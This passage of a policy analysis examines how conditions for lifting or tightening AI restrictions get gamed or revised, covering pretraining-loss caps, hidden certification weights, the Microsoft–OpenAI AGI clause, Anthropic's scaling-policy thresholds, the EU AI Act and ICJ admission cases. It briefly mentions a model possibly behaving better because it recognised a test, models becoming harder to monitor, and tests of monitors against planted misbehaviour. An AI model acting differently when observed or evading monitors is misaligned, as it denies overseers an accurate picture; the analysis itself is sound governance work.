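One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, by a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). 机器之心 gives these figures from his post:

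| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A high loss doesn't show that a model is weak because, in Kaplan's words, which Faisal quotes, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

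A limit on loss could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as for the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over neatly, particularly if a cap left developers with no other way to improve.

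Kaplan expects developers under a cap to put their effort into whatever the rule leaves free, as the navies did with cruisers. They would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense training can amplify any flaw in how a task rewards the model. He compared four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Scores improved steadily with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

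The differences are small, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position, since models with lower losses can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the monitoring models would improve too.

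### Making a model look worse

The other drawback Kaplan raises is Goodhart's law. Under a cap on loss, a developer wants a worse loss figure, and it can get one without making its product worse. 机器之心 lists several of his examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a bad figure would lose the developer almost no business. To look weak on a general capability index, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than changes like these.

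Larsen, Lifland and Westover at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. It could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder one would also work. If a model gave one token in every hundred a probability a million times too low, its average loss would rise by about 0.14. A true loss of 0.68 would then be measured as 0.82, well above a minimum of 0.70.

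Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in a LessWrong forum comment that loss is very easy to game. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics would be even easier to game, although deliberately getting a worse result on a particular dataset would be trivial.

The more important problem for moving the bar is that nobody may be able to say what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or splits text into tokens in an unusual way. Either change might be a technical improvement that also raises the measured loss. An auditor who treated it as cheating could be right or could be punishing an innovation, and a competitor on the governing body would have reason to argue that it was cheating.

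### Who would measure and who would revise

So far, the companies have done the measuring themselves. OpenAI calculated its losses on private code that competitors can't test their models on. Anthropic calculated the index scores for both companies, using its best internal set-up for Claude and the public set-up for OpenAI's models. Pachocki named no adjudicator. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and they think such a party could easily assemble a shared dataset. The third party would probably have to keep the dataset secret, because a developer that knew the text could make its model do badly only on that text.

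Kaplan wants outside evaluators embedded in the companies, with access much like an employee's, and according to 机器之心 both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having them. Evaluators need access to internal systems because published scores can lag well behind those of unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on its index, while its best public model scored 179.4.

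Neither proposal looks like an obvious attempt to hold back a rival. By Anthropic's figures, its best public model leads OpenAI's by 179.4 to 176.4, though the difference in set-ups may account for some of that lead. A common cap on the index would therefore probably stop Anthropic first. OpenAI proposed its limit when its own losses were falling fast. But both companies would be incumbents relative to any later developer, and would know far more than that developer about what each measure rewards.

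Larsen and colleagues hope to address gaming with a standard that "could be iteratively amended over time". A limit on loss could hardly work without amendments, since nobody can list every way to game it in advance. But the power to amend the standard would also let the founding companies change the measure as a newcomer approached the milestone, and they could justify each change by pointing to a real weakness in the old measure.

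Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game four measures than one. But if all four became conditions, an honest developer would be more likely to fail at least one. If a safe system had a 90% chance of passing each, and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, a council that wanted delay could cite a failed measure without changing the conditions.

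### Hiding the weights

Certifiers can make gaming harder by keeping part of the measure secret, which economists call opacity. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. They also report that American law schools gamed a magazine's rankings because it had published how it weighted test scores and graduate employment. The schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test scores, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

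In their model, an agent works on two tasks and only the agent knows which one it finds easier. If the principal publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, the agent puts too much effort into the easier one. The principal can instead prepare two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random. An agent that dislikes risk then protects itself by working on both.

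A hypothetical safety certifier shows how this could work with a pass mark. It scores developers on security and testing, weights one at 80% and the other at 20%, and requires 40 points to pass. One developer has 100 days for the work. It earns one point for each day of security work but only 0.8 for each day of testing, which it finds harder.

If the certifier announces that security counts for 80%, the developer can pass with 50 days of security work and no testing. If a coin toss will decide the weights after the work is done, spending all 100 days on security earns either 80 points or 20, so the developer fails half the time. Splitting the days equally earns 48 or 42, so the developer passes either way.

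Hiding the weights exposes the agent to more risk, and the principal must compensate it for that. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme does better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if it hardly minds risk, or if the principal doesn't much need effort on both tasks. Hidden weights do better than every transparent scheme when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other. A frontier developer usually knows more than its certifier about which tests will be easy for its model, so secrecy looks promising on that point. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may not mind the risk enough for secrecy to work better.

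The danger is that a certifier could choose the weights after seeing the results. Ederer and colleagues find that this discretion works much like a random choice, but in their model the principal wants the work done. Suppose the pass mark in the example were 45. A coin toss would give the developer that split its time an even chance of passing, while an incumbent that wanted it to fail would choose the weights that produce 42 every time. So the certifier should toss the coin before the work starts and leave the result in a sealed envelope with someone else. This would keep the weights hidden from the developer while preventing the certifier from choosing them.

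Rotating test questions works similarly. The certifier could write 10,000 questions at the start and deposit them with a third party, which would draw 500 at random for each test. Developers couldn't train for the particular questions, and the certifier would have no way to make the next 500 harder.

### Changing a metric without moving the bar

A measure can stop working even when nobody games it. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ as the threshold for frontier models (the EU's is lower). Better algorithms have let developers do more with less computation, so the threshold no longer identifies the models legislators meant to cover. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold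 of 10²⁵ for large developers. New evidence supports that change, which serves the laws' purpose and would bring the company's own models more firmly under the rules.

A certifier is justified in changing a metric when it can show that the metric no longer measures what it was meant to measure. When the cause is gaming, this is often easy to show. Suppose a treaty lifts a limit once a developer's monitors catch 95% of planted misbehaviour. A developer reports 96%, but the certifying council suspects that the developer's engineers had seen the test. The council can have a third party write new cases of the same kind and difficulty, then rerun the test with the same pass mark. If the score falls to 70%, the council was right. If it stays at 96%, the council has no evidence of gaming and should lift the limit.

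A council looking for a pretext would skip that step and switch to a different, harder test. It could truthfully say that any fixed test encourages gaming, but that was already true when it adopted the old one.

When a new kind of measure is necessary, the council has to choose a pass mark for it, and can easily hide a stricter standard in that choice. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4o and o3 both had losses just above 0.90, but they scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.90 and then switched to the index, they could set the new limit at either score. Both would count as faithful translations of the old limit, though 127 would be far stricter. The council could guard against abuse by scoring older systems, including those of its own members, on both measures and publishing the results before it chose the pass mark. The council would then need to explain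 why any system that had met the old standard failed the new one.

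## How AI developers and regulators have revised their own criteria

AI developers wrote and revised criteria for years before they began arguing over limits on pretraining loss. They date and publish many of these documents, so anyone can compare two versions and see who benefited from a change.

### The contract that turned on "AGI"

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. Reaching AGI was therefore a condition for lifting Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's best technology.

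The contract became public in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. It is also unclear whether a system that does better work at ten times the price outperforms people.

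According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI would thus be judging its own progress, and could set the bar too low. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

A 2023 agreement made it harder for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under the agreement, AGI also had to be able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming humans, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The condition protected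 Microsoft and the other early investors, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights until its systems could pay them in full. It has little to do with intelligence, since a system that outperformed every scientist would still have failed if OpenAI could not sell it at a profit.

OpenAI's public use of the term was also changing. The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence* traces it from "generally smarter than humans" in February 2023 to Altman's remark in 2025 that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark saw the later remark as a way to avoid regulation. A more charitable explanation is that the first definition was a rough guess about technology nobody had built yet. These statements didn't change anyone's contractual rights, but they can't have made it easier for Microsoft to predict what the board would decide.

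### From a panel to a calendar

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement did not specify who would choose the panel or what evidence it would need. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, which made the panel's decision much less important. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, as well as its access to confidential research methods if that had not already expired in 2030.

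The revenue share alone gave each side a strong interest in the panel's timing. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026). If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, a one-year delay by the panel would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* similarly argues that OpenAI had reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had reason to make that harder.

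Microsoft could get these terms because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure as a more conventional company, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not finish by the end of the year. This resembles hold-up, but Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could develop some products with other companies. An independent panel was also a reasonable remedy for a contract that let one party judge its own case.

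In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they removed most of the terms that depended on that definition and process. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

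| Terms | What would end or reduce Microsoft's rights | Who would decide | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Microsoft and other early investors |
| October 2025 | AGI, but with rights to models lasting through 2032 regardless | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft |
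| April 2026 | Fixed dates and a payment cap | Nobody | Both |

In the last revision, OpenAI gained the cap and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share and no longer had to worry that a panel would cut off its income. Both sides agreed to every change, so neither changed the conditions alone. But as with whaling, Iraq and the foreign courts in China, the restriction loosened without anyone finding that the applicant had met the condition.

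### One Anthropic threshold, version by version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Crossing one of the policy's thresholds adds duties, whereas meeting a lift condition removes a restriction, so raising a threshold loosens it. The duties can themselves be lift conditions when a company promises not to release a model until certain safeguards are in place.

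The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed the most. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model would cross the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The upper level concerned "dramatic acceleration", and its wording has changed three times since.

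| Version | What counts as dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | One year's growth in effective computation, observed or projected, equals two average years from 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI |
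| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but the rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

For the 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that the computation used in training had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. The product is about 35. Two years of growth in a single year would be a factor of 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

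Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) left out both the calculation and the entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic thus dropped the criterion just as a model came close to it. The removal had less effect than the timing suggests, because the main duty attached to the threshold was to write a case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and Anthropic had already promised such reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

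The duties attached to the upper level changed more. In 2025, that level would have required Anthropic to have at least enough security to stop governments from stealing the model. Version 3.0 instead recommended roughly that kind of security for the whole industry. Anthropic itself planned to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and publish the results.

In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified that its threshold meant doubling the pace of progress, since researchers' productivity can double without the pace doubling. It also extended the threshold to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

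Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) made the acceleration test harder to meet. Suppose capabilities improved by at most 10 points a year before AI helped much. Now that the easy discoveries are gone, they would improve by only 6 points a year without AI, but they improve by 13 with it. This would have met the April test, because 13 is more than twice 6. The July test also requires at least 20 points, twice the earlier peak. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas progress may merely stay steady if AI only offsets a slowdown. That reason fits the threshold's purpose, though it came from internal discussion rather than a new measurement.

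### Anthropic crosses its own line

The next developments went against Anthropic's commercial interest. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling only if research automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of it, so the cause of any acceleration matters as well as its size. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

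On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on progress it expected rather than progress it had observed. This was not a reinterpretation, because a projection was enough under the 2025 text and an expectation was enough under the April and July 2026 texts.

Anthropic accepted a duty to get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering such models, although a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have waited for observed proof. Since Anthropic had not declared the threshold met before July, the stricter test could have delayed the declaration by at most four months.

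METR's criticism still shows the weakness of this arrangement. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and judged whether it had crossed it. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, thought Anthropic's August report erred toward reassurance. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, thinking that publication could help other developers speed up.

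### When a model passes every test

A safety test can show that a model is below a dangerous level only if the model fails it. If the hardest task in a test takes an expert eight hours and a model completes every task, the model's limit could be nine hours or nine hundred. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours was too weak to cross either research threshold, so Anthropic didn't need to examine it further. Once models could do those tasks, Anthropic had to examine them further to determine whether they had crossed a threshold. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 performed too well on the tests Anthropic had used to rule out the entry-level threshold for them to still do so. Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level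 colleague, and they said it could not.

The researchers know the job better than anybody outside the company, but they work for a business that wants to release the model. The standard they apply can also change without anyone rewriting it, because as AI takes over routine programming, entry-level researchers spend more time on whatever AI still does badly. A model that could do everything a junior researcher did in 2024 might therefore still be unable to do the whole job as it is in 2026. Anthropic could avoid this by using a fixed list of duties from a given year, much as it measures some weapons risks against what people could do with 2023 technology.

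Harder tests would restore a more objective measure, but they are expensive and quickly become obsolete. Adding 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, with two people attempting each one for comparison, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Even METR, which specialises in long tasks, could not measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. Its best estimate was that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, but the upper end of the range was 60 hours.

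In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic had already replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Both reasons are sound, and test saturation has since strengthened them. But a developer that chooses its evidence after seeing the model can much more easily reach the conclusion it wants.

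So a saturated test forces a revision even if everyone is acting honestly. If the developer makes that revision alone, outsiders can't tell from the new criterion whether it is as strict as the old one. A council overseeing a halt on AI development could face the same problem if it required applicants' models to fail a test of dangerous capabilities and every useful model now passed it. The council would then have to write a new test or keep the halt in place permanently.

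### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic described its 2025 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the overall risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

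OpenAI put a similar clause into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

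The last requirement limits the damage but doesn't stop standards from falling. Suppose every developer has the same clause and scores 10 on some scale of safeguards. One ignores its own policy and releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 4. Under the clause, the others may then drop to 5 if they judge that this adds little risk. Each company would make that judgement for itself, while losing customers to the least careful one.

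In February 2026 Anthropic went further than its footnote by separating what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It no longer promised to follow its recommendations for the industry if other developers did not. Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule before the event the footnote was written for.

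In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many critics thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so "broken" is too strong a description of the text, though other people may have relied on the commitments anyway. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

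Anthropic retained two promises to delay that depend on its competitors. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This condition seems unlikely to be met while OpenAI's best public model is only slightly behind on Anthropic's own index. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level have contained the risk, it will also delay until it matches their protections. With four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, this second promise would apply only 41% of the time.

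### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

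The Commission may change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Act requires it to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. The Commission is therefore both certifier and rule-maker, though with more supervision than the US Commerce Department had when it revised its chip thresholds.

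The instruction could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of that capability. But as computing gets cheaper, more developers pass 10²⁵ with models well behind the leaders, so the Commission would have to raise the threshold to cover only the most advanced models. Developers can't tell from the Act which it would choose.

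### The Digital Omnibus

The same Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies were to rely on technical standards to show that they complied, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start six months after the Commission found that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI in products. Without such a finding, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for most systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

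This was a condition for starting a restriction, but it had the same weakness as a condition for lifting one, because somebody would have to decide when the standards were good enough. Companies that expected to bear the duties help write those standards, and could have postponed the start by working slowly. The final dates limited how long they could delay it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement sets no such date for an applicant waiting for a halt to end.

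The version the Parliament and the member governments agreed in May 2026 dropped the finding and kept the two dates. Most high-risk duties therefore start sixteen months late, and those for AI in products twelve months late. This gave companies certainty, but it removed the public's chance of having the duties start sooner if the standards were ready early. Missing standards were a good reason for some delay, because a company can't easily follow a rule when nobody has worked out how to test for compliance, but they were a weaker reason for fixing the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

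### Which way the revisions go

One might expect organizations to loosen the criteria they set for themselves and tighten those they set for others. Anthropic's changelog, which lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026, is the best evidence on whether they loosen their own. The table omits minor revisions.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of three | Looser |
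| October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that advances AI research | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No unilateral promise to meet the strictest safeguards | Looser |
| February 2026 | Public risk reports every three to six months | Tighter |
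| April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons requires more expertise from the model but less potential damage | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Acceleration must beat a second baseline | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Tighter |

Limits on what Anthropic may build or release have mostly loosened, while its duties to publish and submit to review have mostly tightened. Both trends have exceptions. The research threshold was a new limit, and since July Anthropic has had to share its fully unredacted risk reports with only some employees (at least 200), whereas they previously went to all staff with regular clearance.

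Some of the looser terms arrived close to when the old ones would have mattered. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It explained that the danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that theft by an insider was unlikely to lead to this. It also extended the testing interval after missing the old deadline by three days, because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. Each reason is plausible on its own, but repeated changes of this kind still loosen a company's limits over time.

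The second half of the claim fits these cases poorly. EU legislators postponed duties that bind others, including many European companies. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rule, which was aimed at a foreign rival. Anthropic has asked for American laws to cover more models, including its own. All three seem to have been influenced less by whether a rule bound them than by whom it would burden and whether they cared about that party. An incumbent overseeing a halt on AI would be setting conditions for a rival, so the chip rule is the closest comparison.

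This evidence is thin. Most of the revisions come from Anthropic, and they are easy to find because the company logs and explains them. A developer that published vaguer criteria, or none, would have nothing to loosen. The labels in the table are also judgements, and they give a change in testing dates the same weight as the loss of a central promise. These texts also do not cover the situation that matters most for a halt, because no government has yet had to decide whether a developer has met a safety condition for resuming frontier training.

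## Legal rules and drafting that limit goalpost-shifting

No court has ruled on a condition for lifting AI restrictions either. But the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has twice considered whether members of an organisation may block an applicant for reasons outside the agreed terms. Most of the judges said both times that they may not, but applicants in both cases still waited years to be admitted.

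### The 1948 opinion on joining the United Nations

Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the UN's judgment, are able and willing to carry them out. To join, a state needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, and then a vote of the General Assembly. In 1947 the Soviet Union refused to accept two of Germany's wartime partners, Italy and Finland, unless the UN also admitted three others, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania.

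In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice told the UN General Assembly, by nine votes to six, that a member could not make its consent to a state's admission depend on conditions that Article 4 of the UN Charter doesn't list. In particular, a member that agreed a state qualified could not insist that other states join with it.

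The majority reasoned from the wording that, because membership "is open to" states that meet the conditions, those conditions must be sufficient as well as necessary. If members could add more conditions, they would have "an indefinite and practically unlimited power of discretion", and the list would serve little purpose. The majority also held that a political body must obey the treaty that limits its powers. They found the Soviet demand especially hard to defend because it depended on the merits of other states rather than the applicant's.

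The conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence* are necessary but not sufficient for lifting the prohibition, so incumbents could add new ones after the original conditions are met. One sentence stating that the conditions are sufficient would prevent this.

A rule against adding conditions would still leave gaps. The judges in the majority called the UN Charter's membership conditions "very wide and very elastic", and allowed members to consider anything they could reasonably and in good faith connect with those conditions. They also ruled only on the conditions a member states, and declined to examine its private reasons for voting. A government that voted against Italy while openly admitting it was qualified was therefore in breach, but one that disliked Bulgaria's regime could call Bulgaria insufficiently peace-loving and vote no.

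Four of the dissenting judges thought it strange to let a member vote on a ground it was forbidden to mention in the debate (*Dissenting Opinion of Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read*, 1948). They argued that Article 4 makes its conditions essential but never states that they are sufficient. Some treaties let a state join simply by declaring its acceptance, but the Charter's drafters gave the decision to two political bodies, which normally consider a question from every side.

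They also argued that the drafters "had to look beyond the year 1945" and could not foresee every kind of state that might apply. They thought a member that raised an outside consideration was not adding a condition, because the other members could ignore it. That is true in a body that decides by majority, but in the Security Council a permanent member can use its veto to make its own consideration a condition for everyone.

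### Seven more years of deadlock

The opinion was advisory, so it bound nobody. When the Assembly debated whether to recommend that members follow it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, said no such opinion existed. According to a New Zealand government report kept by the National Library of New Zealand, he claimed that eight of the fifteen judges were on his side, counting the six dissenters and two judges in the majority who had written separately. Others replied that nine judges had voted for the conclusion, whatever else they wrote. The Assembly backed the opinion by 32 votes to 11, with 6 abstentions.

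The vetoes continued in 1952. TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets* reported that the Soviet Union vetoed the admission of Japan, Libya, Viet Nam, Cambodia and Laos, though the Council's other ten members voted for all five. The Soviet Union offered to stop blocking several Western-backed applicants if the Council admitted five communist ones, but the Council refused.

By 1955, blocking applicants had become more embarrassing. According to an American paper published by the Office of the Historian, any member that seemed to block an overall solution would incur the ill will of most others. In December the Assembly asked the Council to consider 18 applicants. The United Nations yearbook for that year records that on 13 December China (then represented by the Nationalist government in Taiwan) vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed 13 of the others. The next day the Soviet Union proposed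 the same list without Mongolia and Japan. The Council accepted it, and the Assembly admitted the 16 states that evening.

Japan's application to join the United Nations had the support of ten of the eleven Security Council members, but the Soviet Union vetoed it three times in three days. Japan joined in 1956 and Mongolia in 1961.

China and Cuba complained that the package broke the 1948 opinion. Its supporters had arranged a separate vote on each applicant, so France could say that the plan respected Article 4. According to a critic's speech in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Political Committee, 28th Meeting* (1955), Canada's representative argued that admitting everyone together fitted "a more realistic interpretation" of the Charter. Australia openly accepted the sacrifice of Article 4 because it judged the benefits greater. The deadlock ended because each bloc had applicants it wanted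 admitted, and the United States chose to abstain on those it disliked.

### Macedonia wins in court and still waits

Greece had made a more specific promise than the members of the UN. Under an Interim Accord of 1995, it agreed not to object when its northern neighbour applied to join organisations Greece belonged to, unless the organisation was going to call the country something other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At a summit in April 2008, NATO did not invite the country to join, but said it would once the two sides had settled the dispute over the name. Macedonia sued Greece that November.

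In *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the International Court of Justice found by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise not to object to Macedonia joining NATO. NATO had taken no formal vote, so the judges relied on letters and statements in which Greek diplomats and ministers had repeatedly described Macedonia's name as the "decisive criterion". Macedonia only had to show that Greece had objected. Proving that the objection had caused NATO's decision would have been far harder.

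Greece also argued that Macedonia had broken the accord first. The judges found one breach, the army's use of a banned symbol in 2004. That use had ended the same year, and nothing connected it to Greece's objection in 2008. An incumbent that cites an applicant's misconduct to justify a refusal therefore has to show that it refused because of that misconduct.

Macedonia had asked the court to order Greece not to object again. The judges declined because they presume that a state found to have acted wrongly will not do so again. They also left open whether Greece could object on grounds unrelated to the name. Judge Xue thought the court should not have taken the case, partly because the ruling could not affect NATO's decision.

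The Government of the Republic of Macedonia announced in *Macedonia wins major ruling against Greece at the Hague Court* that Greece could no longer lawfully object. But NATO did not invite it to join until July 2018, a month after the country agreed to change its name, according to MIA's *North Macedonia marks 5th anniversary of becoming NATO's 30th member*. North Macedonia joined on 27 March 2020, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *North Macedonia Joins NATO as 30th Ally* (2020), more than eight years after the judgment and by meeting the condition that Greece had promised not to impose.

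### What good faith adds

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. This rules out readings that would make a promise meaningless. Greece argued that a clause in the accord preserved all its rights under earlier treaties, including its right to speak on NATO membership. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading because Greece would nearly always have such a right, so its promise not to object would have meant nothing.

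The convention also gives weight to how the parties have applied a treaty, if their practice shows that they agreed on its meaning. Under the hypothetical treaty, a developer could cite the council's first-year approvals of paid auditors as evidence of how the parties understood "independent". The council might answer, perhaps correctly, that nobody had considered the question at the time.

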